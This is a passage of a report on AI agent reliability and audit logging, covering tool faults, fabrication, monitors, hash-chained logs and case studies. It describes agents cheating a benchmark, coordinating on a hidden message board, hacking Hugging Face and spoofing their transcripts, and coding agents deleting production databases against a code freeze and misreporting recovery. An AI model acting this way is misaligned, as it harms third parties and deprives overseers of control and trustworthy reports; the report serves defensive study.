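Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which often failed on a second attempt at a task they had solved. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

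Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, but the detailed charts for τ-bench show severe overconfidence in every model, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated on GAIA, where some recent models got worse. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks on which an agent reported the least confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. With most of these models, an airline would therefore have gained almost nothing by sending low-confidence cases to staff.

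Tool faults and altered interfaces had little effect on most models' performance, but rewording the tasks had more. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when tasks were reworded, but on GAIA several lost a good deal. A misread research question in GAIA can start an entirely different search, whereas a misread airline request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls.

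The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Code can often check these amounts, as in the refund assistant example at the start.

### Limits of the study

The study used only one scaffold (the harness around the model) for each benchmark, so the results describe particular combinations of model and scaffold, and a different scaffold could change the ranking. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the violations and can make mistakes. The study did not attack the agents, so a high robustness score is not evidence that they resist prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues add that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

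The result for tool faults needs the most caution. According to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retried each failed call up to three times before reporting a fault to the agent. The first retry had a 30% chance of clearing the fault, the second 50% and the third 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reached the agent as failures. Nine in ten of those were timeouts, server errors or other explicit errors. Incomplete data made up 5% of them, or about one call in a thousand overall. The high scores show that agents tolerate rare, clearly reported faults.

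### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that solved every task every time would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable would be enough only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks keep appearing. Until then, two models with the same accuracy may differ in consistency, with one failing on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time. A model can also do well on a benchmark's own wording and badly on a paraphrase.

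The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)² for outcome consistency. At 80% accuracy the score can be anything from 0.36 to 1, but at 95% it is at least 0.81 and at 99% at least 0.96. The Brier score rises with accuracy too: an agent that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95 without giving warning of any failure. The paper describes its metrics as independent of accuracy, which is too strong.

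The reply still seems right for anyone running an agent today. An agent that solves a task 99% of the time will probably fail at least once in a hundred runs, and nobody knows which run to check. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable when it works alone.

They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time, so its developer can leave consistency out of the score.

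### Checking the form of a tool call

Operators can make tool calls more predictable without waiting for better models. Most start with a typed schema, which lists a tool's parameters and what each may contain. A refund tool's schema might require the order number to be text, the amount to be a positive number, and the reason to be "damaged", "late" or "other". The harness rejects any call that does not match the schema.

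Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is writing the call. The model generates the call one token at a time, choosing each token from candidates with different probabilities. The decoding software sets the probability of any candidate that would break the schema to zero, so the model can't choose it. The call will have a valid form unless the model reaches its output limit before finishing.

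Output that fits the schema may still be wrong. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) distinguishes calls with invented function names or invalid arguments, which cause visible errors, from valid outputs that break a business rule and fail silently. For example, a $900 refund on a $90 order fits the schema. A schema can even encourage a model to make up values, because a model that hasn't been given the order number must still fill in the required field. Allowing "unknown" as a value lets it abstain.

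Constrained decoding also doesn't help when a model fails to make a call. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on multi-step tasks and found that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote tool calls into its ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial. None of those calls ran. Neither Kraishan nor Vinay compared agents with and without constrained decoding, so their work doesn't show how many more tasks agents would complete with it.

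An allowlist names the tools, commands or recipients an agent may use, and the harness blocks everything else. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends restricting an agent's authority as if the agent were an untrusted account, with checks that it cannot waive.

Such a restriction can reduce how many tasks agents complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave agents tasks in which the operating system refused access to a file, and normally blocked them from changing the file's permissions. With this block lifted, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on 24 tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0% to 4.2%. Many operators would still keep the block, since they often want to prevent agents from getting round a refusal.

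The agents in that study could run 24 shell commands, including `python3`. A Python program can do nearly anything the sandbox permits, so even a short list of allowed commands can leave an agent with wide powers.

### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose an agent asks for a $50 refund and the payment system times out. The refund may have gone through before the connection failed. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $100. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that blindly retrying tools with side effects duplicates writes.

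An idempotency key prevents this. The harness attaches a unique label to the intended refund and sends the same label with every retry. If the payment system has already processed a refund with that label, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again.

The label has to identify the intended action rather than the exact contents of the call, because agents tend to change the contents when they retry. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type of fault. Strictly identical repeats followed only 0.8% to 1.8% of faults. Some of the varied calls may have been legitimate new requests. But if the harness computed the label from the exact contents, a refund retried with a reworded reason would get a new label, and the customer would be paid twice. Computing the label from the order and the returned item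 is safer.

Retries also need a limit. Kaynar and colleagues simulated persistent faults, which never cleared, and temporary faults, which had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so three retries would clear 87.5% of the temporary ones. Agents that retried the same visibly failing call three or more times during a persistent fault answered correctly in only 10.9% of runs. Since agents can't always tell the two kinds of fault apart, it makes sense for the harness to allow two or three attempts and then require the agent to try another approach or honestly report failure.

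Some agents repeat calls that have already worked. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe one that correctly computed a company's average profit, then reran the same code until it reached its limit of ten turns. They propose software that detects such loops and ends the run. In a simulation on recorded failures, the software stopped the violations they had observed and raised no false alarms on harmless tasks. However, their study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o.

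A low overall limit on tool calls can also interrupt useful work. Kraishan capped every trial at 15 tool calls, and 23.2% of trials without any fault reached that limit. A rule against repeating the same failed call would interrupt useful work less often.

Developers have to build most of this themselves. *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports that a survey in October 2026 found no major software for running models, and no gateway between applications and models, that rewrites or annotates failed tool results. Both pass on whatever the developer's program sends.

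### Keeping the tested configuration

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. Pan and colleagues argue that any change to the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow should be documented and the affected parts retested, since the old evidence may no longer hold. Vinay warns that a new model version or a changed setting can disrupt previously stable behaviour.

Pinning keeps these components from changing. The operator requests a dated version of the model instead of whichever version its name currently points to, and stores the prompt, tool schemas and settings with the test results. The harness can also stop the run if an outside tool's schema no longer matches the stored copy. Pinning only postpones the problem, because providers eventually retire old versions.

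A renamed parameter may do less damage than an operator would expect. In Kraishan's trials, agents reacted to the resulting error 91.2% of the time and needed 1.85 extra steps on average. They reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 59.2% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs of the same task. Timeouts and corrupted data also stayed within this ordinary variation, and only the loss of a whole tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. A tester who ran each task once without faults and once with them would have blamed all four faults for differences that mostly arise without them.

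Kraishan used a temperature of 1, so the models chose words with some randomness. Agreement between fault-free runs ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three other models. A temperature of zero removes this randomness, but the Princeton agents still varied when run at that setting.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010. Models add millions of numbers with limited precision, and the order of addition can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word and tool call builds on that choice.

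Deterministic inference removes this variation by performing the calculations in the same order whatever else the server is doing, which usually makes the model somewhat slower. Customers of a closed model can use it only if the provider offers it. Rabanser and colleagues name the causes of the variation but didn't test deterministic inference, so we can't tell from their study how much of the inconsistency it would remove.

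Identical runs help most with debugging and audits, because an investigator can reproduce a failure, but they do not make the agent more accurate. If agent B were deterministic, each exact request would always succeed or always fail, so its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1 while its accuracy stayed around 80%. A customer who phrased the request differently could still get a different result. Since the Princeton agents were sensitive to rewording, a tester of a deterministic system should use the repeated runs to test paraphrases.

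### When a tool returns bad data

The agents in the Princeton study rarely met incomplete data. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on incomplete data and eight other faults, in 2,100 runs. The agents worked with real files and databases on 30 tasks, each with an alternative route to the answer. The share of runs with a correct answer ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the agent, 5.5% to 25.9% of runs ended in a fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In the remaining runs, the agent either reported that it had failed or gave no result.

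The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the system denied permission, agents admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3%. In one such run, an agent received only half the rows, added up the real figures in them, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

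To check that the content of the tool's response was responsible for the fabrication, the researchers changed only that content and kept the point of failure the same. Models fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data were unavailable.

Kraishan found the same weakness with a different method, using a language model to judge whether agents had treated a tool's response as a problem. The judge agreed with a human reader on 85.9% of a sample. Agents treated the response as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though three pairs of models are too few to support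 a general rule.

Telling agents to be careful had little effect. Kraishan told them to check every tool result, and detection hardly changed. Kaynar and colleagues tried telling agents never to invent a value. They also tried a monitor that combines code with a second, stronger model. The code checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool output, and recalculates totals. The second model follows the run after an error and checks that the final answer addresses the original question. The monitor sends doubtful answers back for one revision.

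| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction not to invent values | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor with final checks in code only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| No written reasoning before actions | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor prevented more than a third of all fabrications but only about a sixth of those based on partial data. Errors trigger the monitor, and a truncated table doesn't produce one. The final checks in code miss these cases too, because a total computed from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Removing the agents' written reasoning increased fabrication in every model, so some agents were evidently using it to catch bad data.

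Training may help agents recover from tool calls that visibly fail. Kraishan reports that an earlier project, PALADIN, raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86% by training agents on examples of failed tool calls. Those examples contained execution errors, so the result may not carry over to tools that return plausible but wrong values.

Incomplete data is easier to catch before the model reads it. If a database reports that 100 rows match a query and only 50 arrive, ordinary code in the harness can stop the agent or attach a warning. Range checks can catch other errors, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. An outdated but plausible price passes both checks, so the harness needs a timestamp or a second source to detect it.

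## Reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Code in the harness can stop some failures as they happen. Others are discovered days or weeks later, and investigators must rely on what the system recorded at the time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed within about two days, but nobody worked out whose agents they were for another week.

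### From the first alerts to the reports

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some expected to find clues at Hugging Face.

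The technical report from OpenAI gives most of the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity in an earlier ExploitGym run. On-call staff decide that the run can continue. |
| 4–5 July | An internal server fails late on 4 July. The next day, staff find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
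| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent system it cannot identify. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
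| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports. |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. In June, responders had found that agents were using an internal server as an improvised message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the importance of this finding.

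Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to sort its security alerts and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to do the analysis because the logs contained real attack code, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

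OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this reply is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Until the companies compared records, Hugging Face did not know whose actions it had recorded, and OpenAI had not connected its agents' transcripts to the attack.

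### What the records established

The outside team consisted of two staff members from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the team's six days of work at OpenAI with a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

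Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents, or 58%, took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the participants were at most a few percent of the total. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

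The two investigations disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face later concluded in a technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. The break-in fits both explanations, so investigators could not have determined the motive from a log of actions alone.

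To check how complete their records were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, that estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, but nobody knows the total, so the share recovered can't be calculated.

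### What stayed uncertain

Some transcripts are false in places because the agents had found a way to make them show one command while another ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious experiments, and a more skilful substitution would be harder to spot. The automated search for substitutions also missed at least one agent known to have made them.

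The copy of the message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

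Nobody could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol invented differences between two datasets, and its account of one agent's malicious code submission did not make clear that the submission was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Having another developer's model analyse a sample would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had agreed to let it see the transcripts.

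OpenAI also chose the review's dates, agreed on the seven questions, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the review as limited to 7–13 July. The formal review period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later.

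The outside report therefore documents well what the agents did that week, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of why the earlier alerts led nowhere. METR would like independent investigations to also examine which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR estimates such investigations could take weeks or months.

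### Measuring auditability

Another incident took far longer to surface. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The two cases suggest three intervals worth measuring. Time to detect runs from the first unauthorised action until the operator knows something is wrong. Time to attribute runs until the operator knows which system was responsible. Time to notify runs from then until the operator tells the affected party.

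| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's time to detect | 8 days | 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI's time to attribute | 9 days | No separate date |
| Time to notify | Same day | 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it |
| From first access to notification | 9 days | 84 days |

The Medicare figures are ranges because "in August" could mean any day of the month. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took eight days to detect the attack, while Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July. The same-day notification was less of an achievement than it looks, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and learned only who was behind it.

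Time to detect also leaves out the alarm that OpenAI's monitoring raised two weeks before the attack began, which is the most worrying part of the incident. An operator should therefore also measure the time from the first alert to the decision to stop. Here it was 23 days, counting from the 27 June alert, although that alert concerned an earlier run.

Speed is a poor measure of record quality, so operators should also measure the share of actions that investigators can reconstruct. Calculating that share requires an independent count of the actions, such as one based on the messages that Wijk and colleagues traced back to their authors. Without such a count, a log with large gaps can look complete.

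### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, break auditability down further. Besides what the agent did and who was responsible, they want the records to show whether it followed the rules. This takes five things:

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log records a database query but not what the agent asked or received |
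| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email going out, but not that a check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call but not the one that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Anyone with access to the log can change it unnoticed |

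Most of these can be measured as a percentage, such as the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, or the share of required details that survive for each action. For policy checkability, it is the share of rules for which the record shows whether the agent complied. Checking a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a rule depends on a detail that no relevant entry contains, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds. For example, if a shop requires staff to approve refunds above $100 but its log doesn't record the approver, the shop can't tell from the log whether staff approved them.

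Integrity has four levels. At the first, someone can change log entries without detection. At the second, the log allows only additions. At the third, its entries are linked mathematically, and at the fourth, it has digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation because the other four dimensions are of little use if someone may have rewritten the record.

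They also argue that keeping good records adds little delay. Their evidence comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each call against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed log entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice, since a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

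Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, blocking all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than it records who delegated the task to that agent.

The rest of the evidence is more indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, which suggests that their logs are also unreliable, but the scan didn't test the logs directly. Nian and colleagues built all the tools they tested, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed system. Their delay figure is still fairly convincing, because calculating a signature takes little computation no matter who measures it.

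### How a chained log exposes an edit

Each entry is linked to the one before it by a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the amount of the refund, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint. The chain starts from 1.

| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Refund after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
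|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 57 | $40 | 57 |
| 2 | $900 | 872 | $90 | 62 |
| 3 | $25 | 891 | $25 | 82 |

Suppose an employee tries to hide the $900 refund by changing it to $90. The stored fingerprint for entry 2 is still 872, but anyone who recalculates it gets 62. If the employee replaces the 872 with 62, the fingerprint for entry 3 should now be 82, but the log still has 891. The employee has to rewrite every later entry as well.

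Someone who controls the whole log can do that, so the last fingerprint needs to be stored somewhere they can't reach. If the shop sends it to an outside auditor every evening, the auditor's 891 will not match the employee's 82. This also catches someone who deletes the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. In the toy version, it is easy to find two entries with the same fingerprint. For example, a refund of $1,897 gives the same result as one of $900. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find such a pair.

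The chain protects entries only after the system has written them. If an agent pays a refund through a route that the harness doesn't record, the chain has no entry and no visible gap. An entry that was false when written still passes every check. The substituted commands at OpenAI would have produced false entries of this kind, unless a component beyond the agents' reach had recorded what really ran.

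A chain also does not record why an agent acted. To learn why, Wijk and colleagues relied on the agents' written reasoning, which was probably fairly candid because the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. But a model's reasoning can omit or misstate what drove an action, so it is better for finding leads than for proving a motive.

### Checking an agent's claims against receipts

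A sound log doesn't help a user who reads only the agent's summary. The agent might report three emails from Alice when the search found five, or describe a search that it never ran. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes checking each such claim automatically:

1. The harness runs the tool call and creates a receipt. It contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as a sender or a price.
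2. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, an outside source and so on, naming the receipt it relies on.
4. Ordinary code looks up the receipts and compares them with the claims. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt says three, the user gets a warning.

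Basu tested this on 1,800 made-up agent replies in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error.

| Error in the reply | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claims that nothing was found when there were results | 91.3% |
| Misstates a fact from the output | 89.1% |
| Misstates the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presents an inference as a tool result | 82.3% |
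| Cites a web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of correct replies and about 12 milliseconds of extra time. Each type of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should match the average of the six rates in the table, which is only 87%. The rates by language average 91%, so one of the two breakdowns is probably wrong. It is also unclear why looking up a receipt that doesn't exist would fail 6% of the time.

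Two-thirds of the test replies contained an error, far more than most operators should expect. Even at the rates Basu reports, if 5% of an assistant's replies were wrong, nearly half of the warnings would be false alarms. The invented errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

According to the printed formula, the signature also omits the number of results and the key facts, which the checker reads. It covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two fingerprints and the time, so someone who could edit stored receipts could change the omitted fields without invalidating the signature. This should be easy to fix. A more fundamental limit is that the same secret key both creates and verifies signatures, so an outside auditor who had the key could also forge receipts. Receipts of this kind therefore suit an operator's own checks better than a dispute between two companies.

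A valid receipt shows only what a tool returned, which may be wrong. The agent described earlier that added up half the rows of a table would pass, because its total matched the data it had received. Receipts also don't test whether an inference makes sense. Models don't always label their replies, and the share they labelled ranged from about 85% for open models to 92% for Claude. The software treats unlabelled replies as unsupported, which is safe but produces more warnings.

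### Knowing which agent acted

Receipts and logs need to identify the right agent. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one set of credentials for the internal server, so investigators could not tell from the login alone which agent had done what. The agents gave themselves names on the message board, but this helped only partly. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent.

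NIST also issued tenets on agent identity in October 2026. In practice, giving an agent an identity means issuing it its own credentials, preferably for a single run, and recording which person or agent it is working for. An operator can then cancel one agent's access without stopping the others. Having their own credentials would not have prevented agents from using others they found on the internet, as they did at Hugging Face. The victim of such an attack sees the name of the person whose credentials the agent used, and needs the operator's records to trace the attack to the agent.

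### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would cover the 84 days between the Medicare access and the notification, but the 30 days for which some companies keep logs would not.

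Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to faults and to outsiders who try to manipulate the system. Together the three articles touch on all five properties in this report, but they set no failure rates. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or signatures, so a log that an administrator can edit without detection might satisfy its wording.

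Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was also still a draft in 2025. The European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

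Even then, the duties would probably not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk either, so keeping a log would be its owner's choice.

### The privacy cost of a good log

A log that lets an auditor reconstruct everything an agent did also contains everything the agent read. For an email assistant, that means a second copy of the owner's mail. If an agent opens health records, the people affected will want to know which ones, and a log detailed enough to show this may contain medical data. European data protection law discourages such detailed logs, because it requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

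Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They suggest recording only what the rules require, hiding sensitive details, encrypting entries and limiting who can read them, but they haven't tested how far these measures can go before a log stops being useful to an auditor. Who analyses the log also matters. Hugging Face analysed its logs with an open model on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in them from reaching another company.

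A common technique is to store personal data separately and put only its fingerprint in the chained log. The company can then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. A plain fingerprint doesn't protect something like a phone number, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each number before fingerprinting it, and deleting that value along with the data, prevents this.

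After the details are deleted, an investigator can still use the log to prove that the agent opened some record at 14:05 on a certain day, but not whose record it was or whether the agent had a reason to open it. An operator can delay this loss of information by keeping full details for a fixed period and only fingerprints afterwards. The period has to be longer than the time it usually takes to discover an incident, and the Medicare case suggests that a few weeks would be too short.

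## A coding agent that deleted a production database

A complete log can show which command destroyed a database, but recovering the data depends on what the operator set up beforehand. Coding agents deleted the live data of two companies, SaaStr in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. Both eventually recovered their data, though there had been strong signs that it was permanently lost.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

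Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app for SaaStr on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. People call this practice vibe coding. Lemkin posted about the project on X, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes many of his posts.

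Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On 18 July he reported that it had deleted the production database, which holds the live data. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had run destructive commands after some of its database queries returned no results. It could reach the live data because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and real customers, which Lemkin hadn't realised.

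The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but on 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit had already promised in its quick-start guide that a rollback would include database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported.

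NDTV reports that Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases, gave the agent access to its documentation, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they amounted to a real code freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin had complained that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that there was no way to enforce one.

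According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent currently cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. It can still affect live data indirectly. If the agent renames a column in the development database, the change reaches production when the developer next publishes the app. Replit flags risky changes and asks for approval, but if the developer doesn't confirm that the column was renamed, its data is lost. The documentation also mentions apps that use an outside database. The separation probably doesn't protect that database if the agent can use its login details.

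Replit's *Data recovery* explains that rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code and the development database, but not the production database. The owner has to restore production separately, and by default can return it to any second in the past seven days. Owners can shorten this window or turn it off.

### When the backups seemed lost too

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of its system. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. That volume held the production database, and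 deleting it took nine seconds.

The agent deleted the volume using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

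Railway did recover the database. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting data, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

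Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make clear which one to choose. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the narrower tokens he lists mostly restrict where an action can happen, so a production token meant for managing domains might still have been able to delete a volume.

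### Why a rule in the prompt is not a barrier

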